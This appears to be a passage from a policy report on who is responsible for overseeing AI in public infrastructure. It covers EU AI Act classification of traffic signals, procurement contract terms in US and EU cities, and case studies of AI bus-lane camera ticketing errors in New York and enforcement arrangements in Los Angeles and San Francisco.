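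Under new paragraphs in Article 6, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience and similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception could apply to adaptive signals, which vendors often sell as a way to reduce delay. The provider determines a system's intended purpose, so a vendor could describe its software as purely a tool for efficiency. The classification would then depend on whether a failure would endanger health and safety.

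A regulator could argue that the crossing's safety depends on the software, because it controls the extension that slower walkers rely on. Vendor A might reply that the agency's 20-second minimum keeps the crossing safe whatever the software does, but the regulator would have the better argument. The draft's examples are a provisional guide, because the final guidelines will have to take account of the new wording.

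### The same signals in two cities

Under the draft, a system with a clear safety function is high-risk only if its user is a critical entity. For road traffic, that means a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems that a member state has identified as critical. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. Member states have to consider how badly an incident would disrupt an essential service, including how many people rely on the service, how large an area would be affected and whether there are alternatives.

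Suppose a large city and a nearby town buy identical signal software from vendor A. The government has identified the city's transport agency as a critical entity, but not the town's. In the city, vendor A has all the duties of a provider and the agency has all the duties of a deployer. In the town, neither has any of the high-risk duties, and both have few duties beyond general ones such as supporting staff's AI literacy. If a camera points at grass after a repair, a slow walker is in as much danger in the town as in the city.

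The condition is defensible. The European Commission cites recital 55, an introductory note to the Act, under which point 2 is meant to address failures that could endanger people on a large scale and appreciably disrupt social and economic life. Faulty signals in a small town seldom cause harm on that scale, and the full duties might be too much for a town with one traffic engineer. However, the size of a road authority is a poor measure of the danger at any one crossing.

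A large city's traffic signals might also fall outside the rules, because the draft's road services exclude traffic management where it is not an essential part of a public body's general activity. A transport agency that does little besides manage traffic is clearly a candidate for identification, but a municipality that runs the signals itself, alongside schools, housing and refuse collection, could argue that it is not. How a city divides work among its public bodies could therefore affect whether the duties exist at all, as well as who owes them.

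Vendor A may not know which kind of customer it has, because a critical entity does not have to tell its suppliers about its status. The Commission suggests two solutions:

- Vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements whoever the customer is.
- A critical entity can demand compliance with the Act in its tender without explaining why.

The first is voluntary, and it puts a careful vendor at a disadvantage against a cheaper competitor that skips it. The second should work well if the people writing the tender know to ask. But where the procurement office is separate from the transport agency, it may not know that the agency is a critical entity.

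If neither solution is used, a critical entity could end up running signals that nobody has assessed under the Act, and it is not obvious who would be at fault. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends before the sale. Vendor A has a weak defence if it offers the software to "road authorities" in its documents, since that includes critical ones, and a stronger defence if it prohibits critical entities from using it. An agency that ignored that restriction might have changed the system's purpose and become its provider under Article 25.

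The answer can also change after the sale. Member states must review their lists of critical entities at least every four years, and the town's agency might be added while the signals are still in use. The draft does not explain what would then happen to a system that its vendor had correctly sold as an ordinary product.

The Court of Justice could reject the critical-entity condition. Point 2 refers to "critical digital infrastructure, road traffic", and the word "critical" does not obviously apply to the traffic. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the resilience directive, where the term covers assets and systems necessary for an essential service. That directive makes formally identifying the operator a separate step. If the court read the Act this way, the town's signals could also be high-risk. The condition does have some support, because all of point 2 comes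 under the heading "Critical infrastructure" and recital 55 is about large-scale harm. A vendor that relies on the draft when selling to small towns is taking a legal risk, though probably a modest one while national regulators follow the Commission.

### What infrastructure systems escape even when they are high-risk

Point 2 systems are exempt from three duties that apply to most other systems in Annex III:

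- **Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27).** The public body using the system does not have to carry one out.
- **Explanation (Article 86).** Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can normally ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in it. For point 2 systems, they cannot.
- **EU-level registration (Article 49).** Most Annex III systems go into an EU database that is largely public. Point 2 systems go into national registers, and the Act does not require those to be public.

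Supervision of point 2 systems is also national. The amended Act gives the AI Office exclusive authority over many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, but that arrangement excludes point 2 systems.

A provider can claim that an Annex III system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register the system in the EU database, and Article 49 makes no exception to this for infrastructure. Read literally, the rules put an infrastructure system in the public database if its provider claims it is not high-risk, but put a high-risk one in a national register that may be closed.

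One justification for the exemptions is that sector law already protects infrastructure. If the critical-entity condition stands, this argument is partly persuasive, because everyone using a point 2 system is then subject to the resilience directive. The directive requires critical entities to assess their risks, take measures to withstand disruption and report significant incidents. National rules on signals, drinking water and electricity add technical safety requirements.

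But sector law is a weak reason for dropping the fundamental-rights assessment. The resilience directive is mainly about keeping essential services running, so an agency's risk assessment under it would cover floods, sabotage and power cuts. The corridor's signals never stopped working, so the crossing would probably not appear in it. Technical rules on signals might set a minimum crossing time, but the corridor met it. A fundamental-rights assessment has to identify the groups likely to be harmed, which should have led the agency to consider slow walkers.

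A city that does an assessment anyway could use the draft questionnaire the European Commission released on 16 November 2026. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and describes plans for an online version. An exempt agency would not have to send the results to a regulator.

Security is a more convincing reason for keeping the registers national, because a public list of the AI that protects each power station could help an attacker. That argument is weaker for AI in traffic signals, which cities often announce themselves, as West Allis did with its twelve junctions.

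Losing the right to an explanation makes little difference at a crossing, because the length of a green light is hardly a decision about one person. It could matter much more in electricity supply. If an operator used AI to help choose which district to cut off during a shortage, a resident who depends on medical equipment at home would have good reason to ask how the AI affected that choice.

### What data protection law still offers a resident

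The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation whether it is processing their personal data, and obtain a copy. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law all require safeguards. If an organisation makes such decisions, Article 15 also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

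These rights could help a driver who gets a parking fine in Amsterdam. The number plate and photographs are personal data, so the driver can ask the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, for copies. The controller is probably the city or its tax authority, and the contractor that holds the photographs must help it respond. If two organisations are joint controllers, the driver can ask either one without working out how they have divided the job.

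Article 22 offers the driver less. An inspector looks at the photographs before any fine goes out, so the decision is not solely automated if the inspector really considers each case. The driver would have a better argument if the inspector simply approved whatever the software flagged. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The vendor's trade secrets would not automatically block an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that a regulator or court must weigh them against the person's right of access.

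A pedestrian on the corridor would get much less from the GDPR. The camera missed everyone who waited at the kerb, so the log contains nothing about them. If the city had kept the video, a pedestrian could ask for any images that identified them, but the new camera was pointing at grass. The technician's job sheet and the position of the detection zone would explain the fault, but neither is personal data about the pedestrian. Article 22 does not help, because the software never made a decision about the pedestrian.

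The pedestrian could also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, which has no exemption for infrastructure and applies even when no personal data is involved. But the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act. In the large city, it could cite the agency's duties on monitoring and input data, though those duties would not exist in the town under the Commission's draft.

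## What do city contracts assign, and what do they leave out?

If a town's transport agency is not a critical entity, the town relies almost entirely on its contracts to assign responsibility for monitoring traffic signals. American cities are in much the same position because the United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act.

### How American cities buy AI

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the cities' handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves.

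A full purchase took six steps, though the process varied by city. Broadly, the city published a request for proposals, vendors responded, staff scored the responses, and the winner negotiated a contract, which some city councils had to approve. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a purchase in which ten colleagues had scored every bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration.

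Cities had to sign contracts before they could use the AI, so they agreed to terms on support and monitoring when they knew least about how the system would fail. Once harms appeared, three interviewees regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but cities often did not renegotiate.

Other routes skip several of the steps:

- Below a spending limit, which varies by city, staff can buy what they like with a purchasing card. Free services and cheap subscriptions fall under the limit, and the city accepts the vendor's terms of use as they stand.
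- Companies, foundations and universities donate AI. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software free of charge.
- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.

In one city, the IT director had trouble finding out about purchases below the limit before departments made them. Another city reviewed everything centrally, including donations, because donations also come with a scope of work and a contract.

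The researchers conclude that most AI reaches cities outside the formal procurement process, but nineteen interviews cannot establish a proportion. The claim also fits chatbots better than traffic signals, because a city would not buy adaptive control for forty junctions on a purchasing card.

Infrastructure AI is more likely to avoid scrutiny by arriving as a pilot or under an existing contract. In *Request for Information (RFI) AI Use Case Pilots* (2026), a city invites companies to develop and test AI at no cost for 16 weeks and may then negotiate a long-term agreement. A template memorandum governs each pilot, so the city at least has a document in which it can assign oversight. But a 16-week trial of camera detection could easily end without testing the system in a winter storm.

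Johnson and colleagues heard of vendors that added AI to products a city was already paying for and refused to let the city opt out. A camera supplier could similarly switch to machine learning in a routine update, years after the city wrote its maintenance contract.

Three of the seven cities had responded by creating a separate *AI review*, in which IT staff assess a system however the city acquires it. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template from an American network of public agencies, requires such a review for every new technology purchase that involves AI. The review's value depends on whether reviewers can reject a purchase. In one city, where the council had made the review mandatory, an IT director turned down a vendor that called basic performance data "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere could not reject purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor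 did not meet the city's standards.

### Who monitors the system after delivery?

Vendors often supplied no evaluation of their systems after deployment. Seven interviewees thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job, while four said they evaluated systems themselves. One of the four worked in a department that wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective. The vendor shared no results and gave no guidance on assessing the system, so the staff developed their own metrics.

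Contracts could provide just as little support. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed at most five phone calls, which problems along a forty-junction corridor could use up in one storm.

There is a reasonable case for the seven, because the vendor knows the model and may see the same fault in other cities, and many city employees doubt that they have the time or skill for the work. However, a vendor has little reason to report results that make its product look bad, and one chief information officer valued independent evaluation as a protection against selective reporting. Johnson and colleagues think city employees should do most of the work, because those employees are better placed to decide what matters to residents.

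Part of the disagreement comes from treating monitoring as one job. If a contract assigns "monitoring" to the vendor without saying what that includes, the city might get an alarm when a pedestrian count is zero but have no one checking the street. If the contract assigns monitoring to the agency, the agency may never receive the counts.

The researchers found interviewees through their professional contacts and those contacts' introductions, which skewed the sample towards large cities. Eleven interviewees worked in IT, five in innovation offices, two in management and budget, and one in human resources. None worked in a department that operates signals or water pumps, and the researchers interviewed no vendors or maintenance contractors. The interviews therefore show how buyers see the division of work, but not what a repair technician believes the contract requires. They also took place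 just as the first standard AI terms for American cities were appearing, so they provide little evidence of how well those terms work.

### The standard terms on offer

A single city often has little leverage over a vendor, which is one reason for public buyers to agree on common terms. San José founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023, and by August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies, according to a coalition presentation (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The coalition has two main templates for purchases. The vendor fills in the *FactSheet for AI Systems* with details such as test data, accuracy and the conditions in which the system performs poorly. The Vendor Agreement is an addendum to the contract. It contains ten provisions, on subjects that include performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing, according to *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (GovAI Coalition, 2024).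 The coalition updated both templates in 2025.

The Vendor Agreement binds a vendor only when a city attaches it to a signed contract, and each city adapts it first. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to choose the items they considered most important.

The coalition also offers a hub of reusable contracts with a company called Pavilion, which presents it as a way for agencies to pilot AI without a full solicitation. A shared contract that includes the Vendor Agreement gives a small town terms it could probably never have negotiated, but a town that uses one without the agreement has skipped the solicitation in which it might have added those terms.

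The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (February 2025) turn the AI Act's requirements for providers into promises from a supplier to a public body. The Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position. Using the clauses is voluntary, but they bind both parties once included in a contract. A city using them now would have to check them against the later Digital Omnibus.

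These clauses could be particularly useful to the small town, which can use them to require things of its vendor that the Act does not. The annex that describes the system even allows for algorithms that the Act does not count as AI. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a light version for systems that are not high-risk. Before the EU had settled the Act, Sanchez-Graells predicted in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that most purchases would use the light version, and saw a risk that buyers would choose it opportunistically.

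In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells also objected that the clauses would carry the Act's shortcomings into public contracts. For the town, they arguably carry over only half of the Act, because they give the supplier the design duties but don't require the town to assign anyone to monitor the system. Article 26 of the Act would require the large city to do so.

### Clause by clause

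The table shows who is responsible for each task under the two sets of terms and what reaches the corridor's maintenance contractor, which has its own contract with the city.

| Task | GovAI Coalition templates | European Commission clauses | Maintenance contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Vendor gives the agency a means to monitor performance | Supplier reviews risks throughout the contract | Not bound |
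| Logs | Vendor is asked how the agency can flag problems, for example by reviewing past actions | Supplier builds in logging and keeps the logs it controls | Not bound; its job sheets are not system logs |
| Audit access | Vendor gives the agency a means to audit performance | City may audit the supplier once a calendar year, and after a substantial modification | Not bound; the audit right covers the supplier's staff and sites |
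| Updates | Vendor states how often models change and whether users can keep the old one | Supplier revises the documents and reassesses its own substantial modifications | Not bound; the supplier's manual must list the maintenance needed |
| Incident response | Vendor prepares a plan and remedies incidents; the agency has a plan of its own | Supplier has reporting procedures and corrects any breach of the clauses | Not bound to report a fault |
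| Subcontractors | Separate FactSheet for service providers | No duty to pass the clauses on | Not a subcontractor, because the city hired it |
| Exit | The agency's AI policy covers retiring a system | Supplier hands over logs and, on request, data | Not bound |

#### Monitoring and logs

The European Commission's clauses require the supplier to keep its risk assessment up to date, partly by analysing data gathered after the sale. The assessment covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A badly aimed camera might qualify, because vendor B could warn about it in the manual. The city must give the supplier any non-confidential information that the supplier requests and reasonably needs. Vendor B could therefore get the corridor's pedestrian counts by asking, but the agency would not have to send them unprompted.

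The clauses require the supplier to keep the logs it controls for the whole contract, which goes beyond the Act's six-month minimum. Real-time access for the city is optional. If the procurement office leaves it out, the control room may have to request records after a complaint instead of seeing the zeros as they accumulate.

The GovAI FactSheet includes a good question about how the user can monitor performance "in the deployment environment". For a camera, a useful answer would describe a test done from the kerb. But the form has no question about who should do the test or what to check after a repair.

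#### Audit access

The European audit right is fairly strong. The city can send an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. If the supplier misses the deadline for fixing any defects the audit finds, it is automatically in default.

The city pays the auditor, though, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit reveals a failure by the supplier. Suppose an auditor visits vendor B after the camera replacement. The software works as documented and the manual is accurate, so vendor B passes, and the city pays for an audit that did not cover the crossing. An ordinary camera swap also would not justify a second audit that year, because the swap is not a substantial modification.

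#### Updates

Under the European Commission's clauses, a new version of the system is still part of the contract, and the supplier must revise the documentation at least whenever it makes a substantial modification. The clauses do not give the city the right to receive advance notice of an ordinary update, test it on a separate server, or refuse it. A city that wants any of these rights has to write them into the main agreement.

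The contract requires a new conformity assessment only after modifications "by the Supplier". If the maintenance contractor retrained vendor B's detector to find more wheelchair users, the contract would not require vendor B to reassess it, and the contractor would not have agreed to do so either.

Vendors state on the FactSheet whether users can stay on the current model when a new one appears, but their answer does not by itself give the city that right. The Vendor Agreement requires the vendor to keep the FactSheet accurate (Polsky and Doty, 2024, *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*). A vendor that withdrew the choice would apparently have to update the FactSheet, but could still install the new model.

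#### Incident response

Under the European clauses, a supplier that has reason to think its system no longer meets them must correct it immediately and inform the city. A comment from the city can prompt this. If the control room had passed the resident's complaint about the crossing to vendor B, the vendor might have had a contractual duty to investigate. But the resident's call reached only the city's general number, and the clauses do not cover how a city should route complaints.

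They also set no deadline for telling the city about an incident. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), Australia's model clauses explicitly require a seller helping a federal agency develop an AI tool to notify the agency of disruptions to critical infrastructure and harm to people or property. The seller must also include a "circuit breaker" that can stop the system immediately.

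#### Subcontractors and exit

The supplier's technical documentation must describe any pre-trained systems and third-party tools the supplier has used, along with the licences or other contracts that cover them. A city could then learn which company's model is inside vendor B's camera. The clauses do not require vendor B to impose the same terms on that company, although the main agreement might.

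At the end of the contract, the supplier hands over its logs. On request it also hands over the city's data and, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the data it used to train and test the system. Two optional clauses matter more if the city will keep using the equipment. One requires the supplier to provide what the city needs to manage the risks itself. The other allows the city or a third party, such as a repair firm, to use the supplier's data to develop the system further. Without these clauses, the agency could own working cameras with no one responsible for reviewing their risks.

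#### Why the maintenance contractor is missing

A contract ordinarily binds only the parties that sign it. The city could attach either set of terms to the maintenance contract as well, but most of them would make little sense there, because a repair firm cannot document how someone else trained a detector or redesign it to have a stop button. The corridor's contractor needed to test the detection after each replacement, tell the control room that the camera was new, and keep the job sheet. The model terms include none of these duties because their drafters wrote them for companies that supply AI.

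The European Commission's contract clauses and the EU AI Act both require the supplier's manual to cover maintenance, which makes the manual the closest link between the supplier and the maintenance technician. But the supplier gives the manual to the city, and the technician may not know it exists if the procurement office files it and the maintenance contract doesn't mention it.

### What vendors put in their fact sheets

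A disclosure form helps only if the vendor fills it in with useful information. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two reviewers scored them against a published rubric, and the team interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

Twenty-one of the 39 contained no performance results, and most of those named a metric but gave no figure for it. Other vendors reported results such as 90 per cent accuracy without describing the test data, and none used a public dataset that would let a buyer compare products. Vendors did better at explaining what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 received the top score for this.

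The interviews suggest three reasons for this. Vendors see the form partly as advertising, since the coalition publishes completed copies in a searchable registry. They also worry that competitors will read anything they disclose. Some don't have the answers because they built their product on another company's model and cannot see how that company trained it. The team advises using the form to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots and testing for evidence. Few of the products that Kuehnert and colleagues describe control physical equipment, so makers of traffic detectors might answer better, but a city that relied on the form alone would still be taking a considerable risk.

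Polsky and Doty are more hopeful about the power of public buyers. They argue that technology companies do not want to make different products for different states, and that state and local agencies are important customers, so common terms should push the whole market towards disclosure. Doty works on AI for San José, which leads the coalition. But they also describe a translation company that refused to reveal its accuracy during a competitive bid. Johnson and colleagues heard many more accounts of uncooperative vendors than of helpful ones. One helpful vendor, a drone company, disclosed its system's limitations, which helped a city avoid using the system where its accuracy was low.

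A city's leverage also depends on what it is buying. For off-the-shelf products, the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests comparing the vendor's standard licence with the city's requirements to find the gaps. A city buying custom work can write its requirements into the contract from the start. The guide warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. That is a fair warning about guarantees of accuracy in all weather, but it seems a weak reason to leave out a kerbside test that would take a technician a few minutes.

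### Terms that reach beyond the vendor

Some American buyers' terms bind a wider range of contractors. WMATA, the transit authority that runs Washington, D.C.'s metro and buses, has standard AI terms for its contracts. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms* (2026) cover any contractor that provides or uses AI in carrying out the contract, and they define AI broadly enough to include simple statistical methods.

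The contractor must test the AI before supplying it, run a documented programme to monitor its risks, and promptly report any material ones. It may not train AI on the authority's data without written permission. If the same rule applied to the corridor, the agency would decide whether anyone retrained the detector on local footage.

A repair firm that installed a camera with built-in detection software would arguably be providing AI, and so would have to run its own risk programme. That is a heavy burden for a company that changes cameras, but it gives someone at the cabinet a duty to look for faults. The terms are less helpful to the agency's own staff, because they contain no clause on keeping logs, on audits by the agency or on stopping the system, and the contractor audits itself. The authority can ask about risks and require reasonable action, and it has an indemnity against third-party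 claims.

At the federal level, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has drafted a contract clause on AI. The *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would make a contractor responsible for any outside "service provider" whose AI it supplies or uses in the work, even if that company is not its subcontractor. According to *AI for Government*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the government could suspend a system that did not comply, and the contractor might have to pay for decommissioning it.

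This approach saves the buyer from working out who made each part. It also relies on the contractor's ability to control the service provider, which is doubtful where a small integrator depends on a large model developer. Another legal commentary, JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors*, notes that the wording could cover companies that only use AI while doing other work. On the corridor, a technician who opens the camera's set-up screen might be "using" vendor B's system. The repair firm would then be responsible for vendor B, which probably nobody intended.

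The clause was still a draft in August 2026, when a contractors' group argued that it was too broad and might discourage companies from using AI (CGP, *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments*, 2026). It would apply to federal purchases, so a city that wanted it would have to copy it into its own contracts.

State purchasing rules mostly require contractors and vendors to provide information. California's state contractors use the California Department of General Services' *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) to report any generative AI they use in performing a contract, and they update the report if they start using more. The form covers a repair firm's chatbot but would not normally cover a traffic detector that recognises pedestrians, because the detector isn't generative AI. Virginia's approach fits infrastructure better. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* covers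 a vendor's testing, security and training data during the purchase, and the results feed into the contract. A separate plan covers how the agency will deploy and operate the system. Both states' rules are for their own use of AI, so a city elsewhere can treat them only as examples. The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* calls for bidders to include a section on system management and oversight, so bidders at least address oversight before anyone signs the contract.

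### What American guidance and state law add

In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. Maintenance companies are not among them. Under the framework, owners and operators should monitor how AI systems perform in use and share the results with developers, and the corridor lacked a similar arrangement.

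The framework is now mainly of historical interest. The department developed it with an advisory board created under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The framework was voluntary, so revoking the order did not end any legal duty to follow it.

In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australian and other partner agencies published principles for AI in *operational technology*, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps and signal controllers. They advise operators to find out from vendors how their products use AI, to keep people responsible for safety, and to plan for the AI's failure. This is sensible advice for a city drafting a contract, but it is not binding, and it leaves the operator to arrange what the other parties will do.

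State statutes are binding, but those that separate developers from deployers do little to divide oversight of infrastructure. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 defines the two roles separately, but its main provisions forbid certain harmful uses of AI and do not settle who monitors a system after installation. Colorado's legislature separated the roles more clearly in a 2024 act, whose start it later postponed. That act covered important decisions about individuals, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, which do not include the timing of traffic signals.

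Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 comes closest to covering the corridor. Where a critical AI system controls critical infrastructure, the act requires only the deployer to adopt a risk-management policy, which must take account of a recognised standard. If the act covered a city's signals, the deployer's policy could require a test after every camera replacement, but the repair firm would have to carry out the test only if its contract required it.

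## What has gone wrong where several parties shared the checking?

In 2024, AI cameras on New York City buses led to about 3,800 wrong tickets, although city staff were supposed to review every one. In Flint, Michigan, the share of excavations that found lead pipes fell steeply in 2018, after a new contractor stopped using a university team's AI predictions of where to dig. Both AI systems made recommendations for people to act on, and neither controlled any equipment.

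### From a bus camera to a fine

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs New York's buses and hires the camera companies, but a city agency, the Department of Transportation (DOT), decides who gets a ticket. A bus-lane ticket goes through these steps:

1. A camera on the bus looks for vehicles stopped in the lane, and a small computer on board analyses the images. Hayden AI, a San Francisco company, supplies both.
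2. Another bus must see the same vehicle in the same place at least five minutes later, because drivers may stop briefly to drop off passengers or goods.
3. The system sends the number plate, location and time to the DOT, as METRO Magazine describes.
4. The camera contractor and DOT technicians review the recording.
5. The DOT sends the vehicle's owner a notice of liability, with a photograph and a link to the video.
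6. If the owner challenges the notice, the city's Department of Finance rules on it.

*New York City Bus Lane Camera Enforcement* (NYC DOT, 2024), which covers 2022 and 2023, is the source for most of this sequence. The cameras now also catch vehicles that are double-parked or blocking bus stops, as the MTA announced in June 2024. Fines start at $50 and rise to $250 for a fifth offence within a year, according to the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*. The money from bus-mounted cameras goes to a fund that the MTA can draw on, so the DOT has no direct financial reason to approve doubtful tickets.

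Review seems to have made a real difference in those two years. Bus cameras recorded about 500,000 possible violations and the DOT issued 229,442 notices, so fewer than half led to a ticket. Some of the others had blurred images or showed emergency vehicles. The figures don't separate the contractor's rejections from those by the DOT's own technicians.

Some mistakes still got through. Owners challenged 14 per cent of the notices, and the Department of Finance found them not guilty in about 13,000 cases, roughly four in ten challenges. For the DOT's fixed cameras above the street, the rate was about two in ten. A not-guilty ruling does not prove that the camera was wrong, because the driver may have had an excuse that the video didn't show. But some people who receive a wrong $50 ticket probably just pay it.

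### The wrong tickets of 2024

The MTA said its AI bus cameras had wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, more than 870 of them legally parked. The errors affected two routes, the M79 in Manhattan and the Bx35 in the Bronx, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*.

The MTA blamed two mistakes in how the system was set up. First, the system did not treat gaps in the M79 route's bus lane as legal parking, although drivers may park there under the city's alternate-side rules, which ban parking on one side of the street at set times. Second, drivers were fined while both routes were still in the 60-day warning period that state law requires for new enforcement. Most of the other 2,900 or so drivers may well have blocked the lane, but they should have received only a warning.

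The explanation for the Bx35 is incomplete. That route already had bus-lane cameras in 2023, and METRO Magazine reported that on such routes the new warning period covered only double parking and bus-stop violations, while bus-lane fines continued. Perhaps the Bx35 drivers had committed one of the newer offences. Whether a driver got a warning or a fine depended on the route, the date and the offence, so someone had to keep all three settings correct.

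Charley Territo of Hayden AI said that the problems "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and were "really a configuration issue", according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). That may be true, since the cameras could have recognised each car, read its plate and recorded its position correctly. But the system also needs a correct map and calendar to determine whether a parked car is breaking the rules. A city that tested only how well the AI recognised vehicles would miss errors in the map or calendar.

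George Han, who parked on East 79th Street, had received about ten tickets and knew that the spots were legal, but neither NBC New York nor OPB reports who first connected the separate complaints.

The MTA said that it had corrected the settings, that all 3,800 tickets had been reversed and that any payments were being refunded. Hayden AI also said the errors had been fixed. Neither statement makes clear which organisation changed the settings, or whether anyone changed the human review. The DOT declined to tell NBC how its reviewers had missed hundreds of wrong tickets, or how many reviewers it has. The city's traffic cameras, including those for speeding and red lights, issue more than 40,000 violations a day.

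### Why the safeguards did not stop them

The two-bus rule did not help, because it protects drivers who stop briefly. A car legally parked all morning will still be there when the next bus passes.

Tim Minton, the MTA's communications director, told NBC that the warning period is partly meant to work out problems before anyone receives a real ticket. A driver warned for parking legally could have complained before owing any money, and the agencies could have corrected the map. But because the dates were wrong too, drivers received fines during the weeks meant for finding such errors.

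That left the human reviewers, who needed to know the rules for each stretch of kerb to reject the 870 tickets issued to legally parked cars. Sometimes the photograph should have been enough, as with the ticket of one driver, Johnatan Cuji, which showed the car in a legal parking zone. In other cases reviewers may have needed an accurate map, and if their screens displayed the system's own map, it would have repeated the error. It is not known what the reviewers could see.

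For most of the other tickets, reviewers could not have caught the mistake from a picture alone. They would have seen a car in a bus lane and needed to know that the route was still in its warning period. The DOT sends the warnings, so in principle it had that information, but the technicians who watched the recordings may not have had the dates.

The DOT was responsible for reviewing individual tickets, but no one has been publicly identified as responsible for checking the map and the warning dates before fines began on each route. The MTA had hired the vendor, the DOT issued the warnings, and Hayden AI had supplied the system that applied the settings, so any of them might reasonably have done this check. That does not show that sharing the work caused the errors. A single agency could also have loaded a wrong map, and it might not have had a separate office to review the tickets.

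The MTA has also agreed to pay another company $58 million to equip 1,000 more buses. Unless the two companies share a map, a change to a street's parking rules will have to reach both systems.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera* concerns a different programme, but it gives some idea of how a contractor and the agency can divide reviewing. It found that the DOT generally monitored the cameras well but had problems overseeing rejected violations. The contractor had rejected hundreds of thousands of recorded incidents before any DOT analyst saw them, according to Streetsblog's *Audit* (2024). If bus-lane review works in the same way, the DOT cannot easily judge whether its contractor rejects the right cases. That would not explain the wrong tickets of 2024, though, because reviewers failed to reject those cases.

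### Los Angeles: one agency collects evidence, another decides

Los Angeles also divides bus lane enforcement between two public bodies. LA Metro, the county's transit agency, installs the cameras, prepares the evidence and shares it with the City of Los Angeles. The city decides whether there was a violation, issues the citation and handles any challenge. LA Metro's *Bus Lane Enforcement Pilot Program* (2023) describes a written agreement to set out these roles. Metro planned to take only enough of the fines to cover its costs and leave the rest to the city.

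A month-long trial on two buses in 2021 suggests how much the city's decision matters. Hayden AI's cameras flagged 823 vehicles, of which 756, or 92 per cent, were valid violations. If every detection had led to a ticket, about one in twelve tickets would have been wrong. The trial also checked for missed violations, which many accuracy figures leave out. In a limited sample, the system caught 81 per cent of the vehicles blocking the lane.

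Before the cameras arrived, officers typically issued about 570 bus-lane tickets a month, according to Government Technology. An officer on the street can read the parking signs, but someone reviewing a short recording may have to trust the system's map. Metro's report to its board does not assign responsibility for keeping that map up to date. The agreement with the city was still a draft at the time, so the final version may have assigned it.

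West Hollywood and Santa Monica started using the same vendor's system on 1 July 2025, according to a press release from Hayden AI (2025). Metro planned to collect evidence across the county while each city enforced its own rules, so West Hollywood would decide on violations within its borders. A single bus trip could then produce evidence for two sets of reviewers, and the map would have to show where each bus lane ends and where each city's authority ends.

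Responsibility for the equipment is also shared. Under the Los Angeles plan, the vendor installs the first cameras on each type of bus and Metro's staff install the rest, but the vendor maintains all of them. If a camera that Metro installed points the wrong way, the two may disagree about whether installation or maintenance was at fault.

### San Francisco: more of the work in one agency

*SFMTA approves $55 million contract to upgrade Muni transit lane enforcement cameras* (Chinn, 2026) reports that the board of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) approved a three-year contract with Hayden AI on 17 November 2026. The agency can extend it by up to three years. The contract is worth up to $55 million and initially covers 212 vehicles, but it still needs approval from the city's Board of Supervisors, according to *SFMTA Approves $55 Million AI Camera System* (Maxwell,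 2026). The supervisors had not approved it by early December 2026 and expect to consider it in February 2027. The SFMTA tentatively plans to start sending warnings in May 2027 and fines in July.

The SFMTA runs the buses and employs the parking officers who issue citations. It has had cameras on buses since 2008, but officers have to retrieve the recordings by hand and search thousands of hours of video, according to KQED's *Muni Targets Bus Stop, Transit Lane Double-Parking With Proposed AI Cameras*. Under the proposed system, AI would pick out short clips for them.

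| Step | New York | Los Angeles | San Francisco (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the buses | MTA | LA Metro | SFMTA |
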